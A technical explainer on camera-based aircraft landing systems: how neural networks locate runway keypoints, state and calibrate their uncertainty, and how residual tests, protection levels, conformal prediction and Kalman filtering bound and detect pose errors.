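Perspective makes it possible to tell yaw from a sideways offset. Yaw moves near and far objects in the image by almost the same amount, whereas an offset moves near objects more. If the runway in the example is 3 kilometres long, its far end is 4 kilometres from the camera. One degree of yaw moves both ends by about 128 pixels. An offset of 17 metres moves the threshold by 128 pixels but the far end by only 32, a 96-pixel difference that is easy to measure.

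The runway's side lines contain the same information. If extended towards the horizon, they meet at a *vanishing point*, whose position in the image depends on where the camera points and not on where the aircraft is. The vanishing point therefore gives the heading relative to the runway, and the slant of the side lines then gives the offset.

The separation works poorly when the two ends of the runway are at nearly the same distance from the camera. For a runway 1 kilometre long seen from 5 kilometres away, each metre of offset changes the difference between the two ends by a quarter of a pixel, so a one-pixel error in that difference causes an offset error of about 4 metres, compared with 0.18 metres in the earlier example. Haze that hides the far end has a similar effect at any distance.

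Pitch, the angle of the nose up or down, is just as easy to confuse with height. At a distance of 1 kilometre, one degree of pitch looks like 17 metres of height, which would move the point where a three-degree path meets the ground by more than 300 metres.

One way to avoid both confusions is to take the aircraft's attitude from another instrument. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus system that can take attitude from inertial sensors and solve only for position, which requires as few as two well-placed keypoints. However, any error in that attitude, or in the camera's mounting angle, shifts the estimated position, by 1.7 metres at 1 kilometre for a tenth of a degree. The position estimate is also no longer fully independent of the inertial system.

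### Daedalean's six measurements

Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using the four corners alone. Trees and weather can hide corners, and the near ones leave the picture once the aircraft passes the threshold. A small error in one corner also changes the angle between the side lines, from which the system calculates height. Daedalean's extractor instead outputs six numbers:

- the horizontal and vertical position of the vanishing point, which mainly give yaw and pitch
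- an inclination angle, which accounts for roll
- the angle between the two side lines (the *left-right angle*) and the direction of the line midway between them (the *bisector angle*), which together give height and sideways offset as multiples of the runway's width
- the distance in the picture from the vanishing point to the threshold, which gives the distance to the runway

The database supplies the runway's width in metres, and a fixed formula calculates the pose. If the database is correct and the outline on the pilot's display matches the runway, the pose must also be correct, regardless of how the network works internally, although no pilot could see an error of a pixel or two in the outline.

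The engineers then calculated how strongly distance, altitude and lateral deviation respond to a small error in each of the six numbers. They used a runway 30 metres wide, distances from 500 metres to 3 kilometres and descent angles from 2.5 to 8 degrees. Most combinations had little effect. The exceptions were these:

| Output | Sensitive to errors in | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Left-right angle | Medium distance, far to one side |
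| Distance | Bisector angle | Medium distance, low altitude |
| Altitude | Left-right angle | Long distance, high altitude |
| Lateral deviation | Left-right angle | Far to one side |

Geometry explains the altitude result. For an aircraft on the centreline, height equals half the runway's width divided by the tangent of half the left-right angle. At 1 kilometre from a 50-metre-wide runway, on a normal approach, the aircraft is about 68 metres up and the angle is about 40 degrees. An error of one degree changes the calculated height by 1.8 metres. At 3 kilometres, the aircraft is about 172 metres up, and the same error changes the calculated height by more than 10 metres. The lines also look shorter from this distance, which makes their angle harder to measure.

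The study found that, for an aircraft aligned with the runway and less than 1 kilometre away, estimates of distance, altitude and glide slope were very robust to errors in all six numbers. This is encouraging, but the calculation covered only aircraft pointing parallel to the runway at 60 metres or higher, so it leaves out crosswind approaches and the whole flare.

### How a network states its own uncertainty

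The least-squares formula needs a standard deviation for every keypoint. A fixed value would often be wrong, because a corner is easier to locate in a sharp image than in a hazy one. Researchers therefore train the network to output two numbers for each coordinate, a best estimate *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. Together they describe a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for the coordinate's true value.

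The training pictures come with the true position of each corner but not with a correct value of *σ*. The network has to learn that from its own errors, and it does so by minimising the *negative log-likelihood*, which is low when the distribution gives the true position a high probability. For one coordinate with true value *u*, it is:

(*u* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ log *σ*² + a constant

The first term penalises a large error, especially when *σ* is small, and the second penalises a large *σ*. If the network is wrong by two pixels, the two terms add up to 2.0 for a stated *σ* of one pixel, 1.2 for two pixels and 1.5 for four. The sum is lowest when *σ* equals the size of the error. Because the error is not available to the network when it outputs *σ*, it learns to output the typical error size for similar images.

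For several coordinates together, the standard formula is ½ *r*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*r* + ½ log |*C*| plus a constant, where |*C*| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Klushyn and colleagues give it in this form. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, omit the ½ before the logarithm. A network trained with their printed version will be overconfident, because minimising it gives a variance half as large as it should be and a standard deviation about 29% too small. The omission may be only a misprint, since the formula would be correct if the logarithm contained the determinant of *L*, which the paper defines as a square root of the covariance matrix.

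Two properties show whether the stated uncertainty is useful. *Calibration* is how well it matches the actual errors, so a well-calibrated network's 95% ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. *Sharpness* is how narrow the ranges are. A network that stated the same large uncertainty for every picture could be calibrated on average, but its output would not help the computer decide which corners to trust.

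### Accuracy and calibration in the image

Valentin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on LARD, a public collection of labelled runway images, to locate the runway's four corners. For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores. An operation called *soft argmax* then converts the scores into probabilities and takes the average position weighted by those probabilities. The average can fall between grid cells, so the result can be more precise than the grid.

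The researchers compared soft argmax with a conventional output stage on three standard networks. The mean error fell from 1.46 to 0.80 pixels with ResNet18, from 2.50 to 0.65 with ResNet50 and from 10.59 to 0.50 with EfficientNet B5. The last comparison overstates the benefit of soft argmax, because the conventional version evidently did not work well with that network. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

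These errors are measured in a cropped picture of 224 by 224 pixels. When a runway was too large for the crop, the researchers halved the picture's resolution until it fitted. The example runway at 1 kilometre would need one halving, so half a pixel in the crop would equal one camera pixel, or about 0.14 metres sideways. The test also supplied crops guaranteed to contain the whole runway, so the results do not include detection errors.

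In tests with ResNet18, the stated uncertainty was close to calibrated, with a typical standard deviation of about one pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest widening every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. The loss formula as printed would also produce overconfidence, but fully correcting for it would require widening them by 41%.

Klushyn and colleagues added uncertainty estimates to a network that could already locate keypoints. They froze the original network and trained an extra part to output a covariance matrix for each keypoint. This leaves the keypoint positions unchanged, which matters if a company has already validated them. They then used a separate set of images to find a correction factor for the stated uncertainties.

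The method was first tested on photographs of people, where large errors were more common than a Gaussian predicts. With the larger version of one network, the stated and actual coverage differed by an average of 6 percentage points. The gap fell to 0.2 points when the Gaussian was replaced with a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails.

The landing experiments used more than a million real images from approaches at several airports, from about 6 kilometres out to touchdown, by day and by night. The Gaussian fitted the errors on these images much better, and calibration in the image was good for both near and distant runways. Discarding the most uncertain keypoints improved calibration further. But if a system starts with only four corners, discarding one leaves six measurements for the six unknowns of the pose, with no extra measurements to check them against.

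### From uncertain keypoints to an uncertain pose

What an autopilot needs is the uncertainty of the position in metres. In their 2024 study, Valentin and colleagues compared three ways to calculate it from the uncertainty of the corners:

- *Repeated least squares* adds random errors to the corner positions, solves for the aircraft's position again, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of the answers is the uncertainty.
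- *Linear approximation* solves the problem once and treats the geometry as a straight-line relationship close to the answer. The covariance of the position is then roughly (*J*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*J*)⁻¹, where the matrix *J* describes how far each image coordinate moves for a small change in position.
- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) starts with a rough range of possible positions and draws many samples from those that agree with the measurements.

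With 300 samples, repeated least squares took 188 milliseconds and MCMC took 105. The linear approximation took 0.4 milliseconds. A camera that takes six images a second leaves 167 milliseconds to process each one, so repeated least squares would have been too slow on the computer used in the test.

The researchers tested the three methods on 300 simulated positions between 4 and 6 kilometres from a large runway. When the corner errors were Gaussian and uncorrelated, all three were well calibrated and about equally sharp, which favours the linear approximation because it is the fastest. When the errors had a long tail, the linear approximation failed, while the other two stayed calibrated and MCMC was the sharper of them. MCMC had an advantage in this test because its rough starting range was centred on the true position, which a real aircraft would not know. The researchers report that a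 poor starting range makes the result less sharp but leaves it calibrated.

All three methods were overconfident when corner errors were correlated but the calculation treated them as independent. Such correlations had appeared in real measurements. If four corners each have an independent sideways error of one pixel, their average has an error of half a pixel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has an error of 0.88 pixels, and assuming independence understates it by more than 40%.

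This affects both recent keypoint networks. The 2025 network of Valentin and colleagues outputs a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, and the Airbus system treats different keypoints as unrelated. Only Daedalean's extractor outputs a full covariance matrix, which adds 21 numbers to its six estimates.

Klushyn and colleagues, who use the linear approximation, found that the position in metres was less well calibrated than the keypoints in the image. They give two likely reasons: the approximation becomes inaccurate at long range, and the calculation assumes that the camera's lens properties and mounting are known exactly. A better network would fix neither problem, so a safety case needs calibration evidence for the position itself.

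Good calibration at ordinary probabilities is also weak evidence of good calibration for rare errors. In the long-tail test, three quarters of the errors came from a narrow bell curve and a quarter came from one three times as wide. A single Gaussian with the same overall spread would pass a casual check, because its 95% range contains 93.5% of the errors. But it predicts an error of more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million measurements, when such errors occur about once in a thousand. The coverage tests of Klushyn and colleagues stop at 99%. The budget for an autonomous airliner allows about one dangerous camera error in two million landings, which is far too rare for such tests to measure.

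### Why calibration on familiar images says little about unfamiliar ones

A network learns from examples how large its errors are, just as it learns where the corners are. If the training set contains hazy images, the network can learn that faint edges go with larger errors. It cannot learn how large its errors are for a kind of fog or terrain missing from the set, and nothing in the training formula makes *σ* grow for such images. Calibration tests will not reveal the problem if their images resemble the training images.

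Although the Airbus system was trained on a million images and was well calibrated elsewhere, Klushyn and colleagues report that it failed in several images taken in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, without consistently stating a larger uncertainty. The conditions there differed from those in its training data. A navigation system that relied on its stated uncertainty would have given the bad positions too much weight.

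Balduzzi and colleagues had a similar problem with one runway. They divided each of the extractor's errors by its stated standard deviation, which should give values with a spread of one. On images kept out of training, the spread was between 0.51 and 0.73, so the network overstated its errors, which is safer than understating them. But they had left the problem runway out of this calculation because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. Guidance at that runway would have been consistently too high or too low. The published figures therefore exclude a runway where the method failed, and a safety case would have to include it.

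The LARD results come from a random split of the images, so pictures of the same runway can appear in both the training and test sets. Valentin and colleagues warn that their network may make badly wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar images, and they add a separate check of whether the four corners fit any possible pose.

Daedalean addresses this by running four copies of the extractor, each trained from a different random start. The combined variance is the average of the four variances the copies output plus the variance of their four estimates around the mean. If each copy outputs an uncertainty of one pixel but they place an edge at pixels 95, 100, 103 and 110, the combined uncertainty is about 5.5 pixels. Disagreement can therefore reveal an unfamiliar image. But copies trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and if all four place the edge ten pixels too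 far left, the combined uncertainty is still one pixel.

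## Detecting wrong measurements and bounding the remaining error

A network that puts a runway corner in the wrong place may still output an uncertainty of only one pixel. The runway's known shape provides a check that does not depend on the network's uncertainty estimate, because the measured corners must together match how the runway would look from some possible position. Engineers developed this kind of check for satellite receivers in the late 1980s, and researchers at Stanford and Airbus have recently adapted it to runway images.

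### How a satellite receiver checks itself

A GPS receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which shifts all the distances equally, so the receiver must solve for four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock. Four satellites are enough for this, but the receiver will then get an answer even if one distance is badly wrong. A fifth satellite lets it check whether the distances agree. If one satellite's clock has jumped and its distance is 300 metres too long, usually no position fits all five distances well. Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) measures this disagreement. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can also identify the faulty one by leaving out each in turn.

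The receiver divides each measurement by its expected error, so that ordinary noise has a standard deviation of one. Close to the true solution, the measurements *z* then follow a linear model:

*z* = *Hx* + *v* + *f*

Here *x* contains the unknowns, the matrix *H* describes how much each measurement changes when an unknown changes, *v* is noise, and *f* is the fault, which is zero when nothing is wrong. Least squares gives the estimate *x̂* = *H*†*z*, where *H*† is the pseudo-inverse of *H*. The mismatch that remains is the *residual*:

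*r* = *z* − *Hx̂* = (*I* − *HH*†)(*v* + *f*)

The last expression does not contain the true position, so the receiver can assess the residual without it. But any part of the fault *f* that has exactly the same effect on the measurements as a change of position shifts the position estimate and leaves no residual.

When there is no fault, the squared length of *r* follows a *chi-squared distribution*, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The receiver rejects the measurements if the length of *r* exceeds a threshold *τ*, which engineers set from the acceptable false-alarm rate.

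### The same test on runway corners

In 2025, Valentin and colleagues applied this test to the runway corners their network detects. The computer fits a pose to the measured corners, calculates where the true corners would appear from that pose, and compares those positions with the measured ones. It divides each difference by the standard deviation the network outputs and tests the total against the chi-squared distribution.

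Four corners give two more measurements than the pose has unknowns, so the test has two degrees of freedom. The probability that noise alone pushes the squared residual above *t* is then e^(−*t*/2). For one false alarm in 100,000 images, *t* is about 23 and *τ* is about 4.8.

The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper appears to reverse its decision rule. It rejects the measurements when the chi-squared density at the observed residual is above a threshold, but a high density means the residual is ordinary. Anyone who implemented it as printed would discard good measurements and keep bad ones. A follow-up by Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, gives the correct rule, which rejects the measurements if the length of the residual exceeds *τ*.

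The 2025 paper simulated one failure, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers computed the residual for their LARD validation images, first unaltered and then with the far corners' reference coordinates moved 184 metres. The residuals for the unaltered cases closely followed the chi-squared curve, and those for the altered cases were clearly separate. This supports the method, but the paper gives no detection rate and tests only one size and kind of fault.

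The separation will not be as clear for every runway. The runway in the earlier examples is 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from 1 kilometre away with one-pixel noise. Moving its far end 184 metres closer makes that end look only about 4 pixels wider, and a change of about a metre in height and 0.06 degrees in pitch explains the rest of the difference in the image. The error would pass the test more than nine times in ten, although it would do little harm.

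The test also depends on calibration. If true errors are 20% larger than the network predicts, roughly the overconfidence found in the 2025 network, false alarms rise from one in 100,000 images to about one in 3,000. If the predicted errors are too large, the test becomes less sensitive. Valentin and colleagues explain this correctly but then recommend slight underconfidence, mistakenly saying that it keeps the test sensitive. Underconfidence is still the safer mistake, because the error bound derived below grows in proportion to the predicted uncertainty.

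### Errors that leave no residual

The residual test, like the stated uncertainty, can fail to reveal that the system has measured the wrong parallel runway. If that runway is the same size as the intended one, its four corners are consistent with each other, so the residual contains only noise even if the position is wrong by 200 metres. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test becomes weaker as corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. RAIM has the same weakness against a spoofer who alters all the satellite signals consistently.

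Two wrong corners can be enough to make the estimated pose wrong without leaving a residual. If both near corners in the example are 30 pixels too far to one side, a pose that is 5.4 metres off, with the nose turned by 0.08 degrees, fits all four corners. Doubling the pixel shift doubles the position error and still leaves no residual.

Other monitors may detect some of these errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into those that check the operating conditions, those that detect images unlike the training data, and those that look for signs that the network is failing. None catches every error, because an image of a parallel runway in good weather may closely resemble the training data.

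### Deriving the protection level

Passing the test does not prove that the corners are right, so the aircraft also needs a protection level, an error bound that allows for a fault the test has missed. Bruvik and colleagues derive one for each component of position and orientation. The numbers below are for their standard case, which has four corners and a total risk budget of one in 100,000.

**1. List the possible faults.** A fault here is an error outside the network's stated Gaussian noise, such as a misidentified corner. Each set *S* of faulty keypoints is a separate *fault hypothesis*. If each of *n* keypoints fails independently with probability *p*, the probability that exactly the keypoints in *S* fail is:

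*P*(*S*) = *p*^|*S*| (1 − *p*)^(*n* − |*S*|)

Here |*S*| is the number of faulty keypoints. The good keypoints alone must determine the pose, which requires |*S*| ≤ *n* − *m*/2 for *m* unknowns. With four corners and six unknowns, the method can cover at most one faulty corner.

**2. Divide the risk.** The algorithm reduces the budget by the probability of the fault combinations it cannot cover, then splits the remainder equally between ordinary noise and the covered faults. Bruvik and colleagues assume a *p* of one in 10,000, so one of the four corners is faulty in about 4 images out of 10,000. The covered faults' half of the budget is about 5 in a million, so the test may miss a fault about 1.2% of the time (5 in a million divided by 4 in 10,000).

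**3. Find the worst direction.** A wrong corner can move in any direction in the image. Some directions change the pose a great deal but leave little residual. The *slope* for pose component *j* measures this:

*g* = |(*H*†*f*)ⱼ| / ‖(*I* − *HH*†)*f*‖

The numerator is the error the fault causes in component *j*, and the denominator is the length of the residual it leaves. For each hypothesis, a formula gives the direction with the largest slope without assuming how faults are distributed.

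**4. Find the largest fault likely to be missed.** A fault shifts the residual away from zero by a distance *λ*, and the larger the shift, the more likely the test is to reject. The algorithm finds the *λ* at which the test misses exactly the permitted 1.2% of faults. Here *λ* is about 7, well above the threshold of 4.8, because noise can partly cancel the shift.

**5. Add the noise.** The protection level for component *j* is:

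*PL*ⱼ = *g*_max · *λ* + *k* · *σ*ⱼ

The first term is the largest pose error that a fault of that size can cause, with *g*_max taken over all the covered hypotheses. In the second term, *σ*ⱼ is the ordinary standard deviation of the pose component, and the noise half of the budget sets *k*, which is about 4.6 in this case. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must declare its guidance unavailable.

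### The bounds for one simulated runway

Bruvik and colleagues calculated these bounds for a simulated approach to the same 3-kilometre runway, using a 12-megapixel camera and independent one-pixel noise. The bounds at 2 kilometres from the threshold depend heavily on whether another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude.

| Component | Full pose unknown | Attitude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track position | over 700 m | under 140 m |
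| Cross-track position | between 24 and 52 m | about 2.5 m |
| Height | between 24 and 52 m | about 6 m |
| Pitch | under 0.5° | not estimated |
| Roll and yaw | over 4° | not estimated |

A rough calculation explains the 700 metres. From 2 kilometres, the near end of the runway is 184 pixels wide in the image and the far end is 74. Suppose the network places one near corner 62 pixels too far out. The near end then looks a third wider, as it would from closer up. The far end would also look wider from there, but by only about 10 pixels, so the four corners are inconsistent by only that much. The test misses an inconsistency of this size 1.2% of the time. The calculated distance is wrong by about 660 metres, and noise adds another 70.

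Supplying the attitude reduces the along-track bound about fivefold and the lateral and vertical bounds about tenfold. When the full pose is unknown, the upper end of the 24-to-52-metre range exceeds both the lateral and vertical alert limits for a satellite approach to 200 feet. Supplying the attitude brings both bounds well within those limits. The comparison slightly favours the camera, because satellite approaches allow a risk of only about two in ten million, and meeting that requirement would make the full-pose bounds about a fifth larger.

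A yaw bound above 4 degrees would be little use for aligning the aircraft, since an airliner at 140 knots must turn its nose only about 4 degrees to counter a 10-knot crosswind. Bruvik and colleagues attribute the large roll and yaw bounds to having only four points in one plane. That explains the roll bound, because roll shows mainly as a tilt of the short lines across the runway ends. It explains the yaw bound less well, because yaw moves the whole runway sideways in the image. The rough calculation that reproduces the 700 metres gives a yaw bound of about 0.2 degrees. The published yaw bound therefore needs an independent check, especially as heading is one of the main things a landing camera should provide.

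More keypoints reduce the bounds. At 1 kilometre with the full pose unknown, the along-track bound falls from over 400 metres with four keypoints to about 32 with twenty and under 26 with thirty. In theory, the noise term shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/2) and the fault term in proportion to *n*^(−3/4), where *n* is the number of keypoints, so with enough keypoints the noise term is the larger of the two.

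The simulation places the additional keypoints along the runway's edges. A real edge line looks much the same everywhere, so a network may have to infer a point halfway along it from the corners. The new point would then repeat the corners' errors, and the calculated bound would shrink without the position estimate becoming any safer. Lights and threshold markings would be better keypoints because each can be seen separately.

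### What a fault rate of one in 10,000 implies

Four corners form six pairs. If each corner fails independently once in 10,000 images, the probability that exactly two fail together is:

6 × (10⁻⁴)² × (1 − 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

The probability of a double fault is about 6 in 100 million. When the full pose is unknown, the four-corner method cannot cover double faults, so this probability must be subtracted from the risk budget. It is only 0.6% of a budget of one in 100,000, but sixty times a budget of one in a billion, the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. With the smaller budget, nothing is left to allocate to noise and single faults, so the algorithm cannot compute a finite error bound.

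There are three ways out under the same assumptions:

- **Better corners.** The fault rate would have to fall below about one in 77,000 per corner, and even then double faults would use the entire budget.
- **More keypoints.** With eight keypoints, the method can cover double faults. Triple faults remain, and their probability is about 6 in 100 billion.
- **Known attitude.** With only three unknowns, the rule in step 1 allows two faulty corners out of four. The remaining triple faults have a probability of about 4 in a trillion. The published bounds for this case cover only single faults, so covering double faults would make them larger.

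More keypoints also mean more pairs that can fail together. Thirty keypoints form 435 pairs, and if the algorithm covers only single faults, double faults account for 43% of the one-in-100,000 budget.

No measurements support the assumed fault rate. The rates used for satellites are based on decades of monitoring, but Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable record exists for neural-network keypoints. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the four-corner bound grows by only about 15%, but double faults already use 60% of the budget, and at a rate of about one in 775 they use all of it.

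Even showing with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent corner measurements without a fault. The 1,261 LARD validation images contain about 5,000 corners, so finding no faults in any of them would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,700. Successive images from one approach add little evidence because their errors are not independent.

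Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that LARD and similar collections consist mainly of single labelled images. These collections lack continuous approaches with independently known camera errors, which engineers need to build conservative bounds. The researchers' simulator produces such approaches but does not calculate protection levels, and a fault rate measured on simulated images would still need confirmation on real ones.

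The budget in these calculations is also per image, whereas the safety targets are per flight hour or per landing. A camera taking six images a second records about 120 between 200 feet and touchdown. If faults were independent from image to image, double faults would occur in about 7 landings in a million. If they last for many images, they affect fewer landings but give wrong guidance for longer. A safety case needs measurements of how long faults last as well as how often they start.

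### When the other assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that corners fail independently. Snow, shadow or glare can easily hide two at once. If a second corner fails in 1% of the cases where one fails, double faults occur about 4 times in a million images, compared with 6 times in 100 million if corners failed independently. At 2.5%, double faults alone reach the limit of one in 100,000. Valentin and colleagues had already found correlated errors in real corner measurements, so the 6-in-100-million figure is probably optimistic.

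The assumption of *Gaussian noise* matters because the factor *k* depends on the far tail of the distribution. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, noise alone exceeds its part of the bound about 28 times as often as planned. Heavier tails are worse. In the long-tailed example from the discussion of calibration, errors above five standard deviations occurred about once in a thousand measurements. If engineers counted each such error as a fault, a keypoint with two coordinates would fail about once in 500 images, which is too often for the four-corner method to work.

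*Linearisation*, the straight-line approximation of the camera's geometry, is doubtful when the error is hundreds of metres. In the 2-kilometre example, an exact calculation shows that the largest corner error likely to go undetected can make the aircraft seem about 590 metres closer than it is. The linear formula, applied at that wrong position, gives a bound of about 555 metres. The shortfall is only 6%, but a protection level should not be smaller than the error it is meant to bound. Linearisation should be much less of a problem when the bound is smaller, as it is with many keypoints or known attitude.

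The much smaller bounds with *supplied attitude* assume that the attitude is exactly right. At 2 kilometres, the residual test would usually detect a heading error of 0.1 degrees and withdraw the guidance. It would usually miss an error of 0.04 degrees, which would still shift the estimated position by 1.7 metres, most of the published 2.5-metre bound. An operational bound must therefore include errors from the inertial system and the camera mounting.

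All these results come from simulation. Bruvik and colleagues plan to test the method on LARD images and state that operational use would first require validated uncertainties and a bound on the real fault rate.

### Conformal prediction, which needs no fault model

*Conformal prediction* avoids both the Gaussian assumption and the list of faults. It uses the errors that a finished network made on a separate set of labelled images, called the calibration set, to decide how large its error regions must be. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, developed a version for keypoints and pose. For each calibration image, they compute a score:

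*s* = max over *k* of *p*ₖ · ‖*y*ₖ − *q*ₖ‖

Here *q*ₖ is the network's position for keypoint *k*, *y*ₖ is the true position, and *p*ₖ is the network's confidence. The score is high when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong position for any keypoint. For 90% coverage with 999 calibration images, the threshold is the 900th smallest calibration score. A new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the calibration scores, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

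The computer then draws a disk around each keypoint, with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the confidence. All the true keypoints lie inside their disks at least 90% of the time, so the set of poses that put every keypoint inside its disk contains the true pose at least 90% of the time. Sometimes no pose fits all the disks, which is a warning similar to a large RAIM residual. Unlike RAIM, the method also allows for errors that move every keypoint together, provided they are as common in the calibration set as in use.

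Yang and Pavone tested the method on photographs of eight objects on a table. With 200 calibration images, actual coverage was generally within 5 percentage points of the chosen level, although the test images included those 200. The bounds were sometimes so loose that they allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees. Calculating the tighter version of the bounds took about 8 seconds, during which an airliner on approach flies almost 600 metres.

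Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction on LARD to the box around the runway rather than to the pose. They enlarged the boxes so that at least 70% would contain the whole runway, and between 73.9% and 77.1% did. Larger boxes help with cropping, since a box that cuts off a corner spoils the next stage, but 70% is far below what landing requires.

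Much higher coverage requires far more calibration images. With *n* images, the smallest failure probability for which the method gives a finite region is 1/(*n* + 1). A failure probability of one in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 images, and one in a billion requires almost a billion.

These images must also be *exchangeable* with those the system will encounter, meaning that shuffling old and new images together would not change their joint probability distribution. Yang and Pavone note that frames from a single video usually fail this condition, and the images from an approach are frames from a single video. The guarantee is also an average over images, so 99% coverage could mean that the bounds fail for one image in a hundred on every approach, or for every image on one approach in a hundred.

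In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) tested Yang and Pavone's method on images that were not exchangeable with the calibration images. They calibrated the method on computer-generated pictures of a spacecraft and tested it on photographs of a physical model. They then used an image-translation network to make the calibration pictures resemble the photographs, and repeated the test. In the table, a silent failure is a set that looks valid but does not contain the true pose.

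| Calibration images | Promised coverage | Coverage, soft light | Coverage, direct lamp | Silent failures, soft light / lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 8.0% / 18.1% |
| Computer-generated | 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 43.5% / 26.0% |
| Altered to look real | 90% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 2.9% / 2.9% |
| Altered to look real | 70% | 92.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% / 3.1% |

The alteration restored the promised coverage in these tests, but in the example images at the 90% level it increased the typical disk radius from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. It also used unlabelled photographs from the test set, which Chenni and colleagues acknowledge is a favourable condition. In their analysis, coverage can fall below the promised level by as much as the *total variation distance* between the calibration and operational scores. This distance is the largest difference between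 the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. To support a risk of one in 100,000, it would have to be smaller than one in 100,000, and nobody can measure it without labelled real images. Runway developers can collect labelled images by recording a test aircraft's true position, but they would need tens of thousands of separate approaches to reach even this risk level.

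## Combining the camera with inertial, satellite and radio instruments

A protection level calculated from one image bounds the error at one moment. Guidance has to continue for a minute or more, and the aircraft already carries instruments that measure some of the same quantities. Designers can combine the camera with them in three ways:

- *Blending*: a filter merges the measurements of the camera and other instruments into one position, which the autopilot follows.
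- *Independent check*: the aircraft follows one source and compares it with another. The camera can play either part.
- *Fallback*: the aircraft follows satellite guidance or the ILS and switches to the camera if that source fails.

If the sources are blended, a disagreement between them may be averaged out. If one source checks another, a disagreement triggers a warning. If one source is a fallback for another, there may be no second source available for comparison.

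### Blending with a Kalman filter

Klushyn and colleagues describe a blended design at Airbus. The camera's position and its covariance go into a Kalman filter, along with data from satellites, the ILS, the inertial sensors and the radio altimeter. A *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's position and motion, and of how uncertain that estimate is, by repeating two steps. For a single quantity, such as cross-track position *x*, they are:

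Predict: *x*⁻ = *x* + *v* · Δ*t*  and  *P*⁻ = *P* + *Q*

Update: *K* = *P*⁻ / (*P*⁻ + *R*),  *x* = *x*⁻ + *K*(*z* − *x*⁻)  and  *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻

The predict step moves the last estimate forward by the measured speed *v* times the elapsed time. The estimate's variance *P* grows by *Q* because the measured speed is not exact. The update step then moves the prediction part of the way towards a new measurement *z*, whose variance is *R*, and the *gain* *K* sets how far it moves.

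Suppose the filter predicts that the aircraft is 2 metres right of the centreline, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A new image puts it 5 metres right, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The gain is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the new measurement, to 2.6 metres, and its standard deviation falls to 0.89 metres.

The difference between the measurement and the prediction, *z* − *x*⁻, is the *innovation*. If their stated accuracies are correct, its standard deviation here is √5, or 2.2 metres, so an innovation of 3 metres is unremarkable. An image that put the aircraft 12 metres to the right would give an innovation of 10 metres, or 4.5 standard deviations. An *innovation test* with its limit at four standard deviations would discard that image, but would discard only about one in 16,000 good images.

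This test can catch errors that leave no residual in the image. If the camera suddenly switches to a parallel runway 200 metres away, the four corners are still consistent with each other, but the position jumps and the inertial sensors measure no such movement. The test won't help if the camera has followed the wrong runway from the start and the filter has no other information about where the right one is.

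It also depends on calibration, which is why Klushyn and colleagues stress the danger of overconfidence in later processing. Suppose the image in the example had a stated standard deviation of 0.5 metres when the true figure was 2. The gain would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, giving each accepted image four times the influence it should have. The test would also become too strict and discard about one good image in 22.

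### Disagreements that a blend can hide

A slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden jump because it can pull the filter's estimate along with it. For example, a filter might have settled at a gain of 0.1, with camera noise of 1 metre and six images a second. If the camera's cross-track error then grows by 0.3 metres a second as the light changes, the innovation settles at about half a metre, well inside its normal scatter. After 25 seconds the camera is wrong by 7.5 metres and the blended position by about 7. The blended error now exceeds the 6.5 metres estimated earlier as the largest tolerable undetected error, and the test has probably raised no alarm.

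The filter can later accept an error it first rejected, because its own uncertainty grows while it discards images, and this widens the test. If the same filter's standard deviation grows by 0.3 metres a second, a constant camera error of 10 metres will fail the test for about six and a half seconds and then pass. Designers therefore have to count rejections and stop using the camera after a set number. Daedalean's runway-tracking software had a comparable rule and dropped a track after a set number of images without a matching detection.

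One defence against slow errors is *solution separation*, which runs several filters in parallel, one using all the sources and each of the others omitting one. If leaving out the camera moves the position by more than noise can explain, something is wrong. *Kalman Filter-Based RAIM for Reliable Aircraft Positioning with GPS and NavIC Constellations* describes this method for satellite receivers, where each extra filter omits one satellite. The method works for a camera only if the other instruments can hold an accurate position without it, which inertial sensors alone can do only for seconds.

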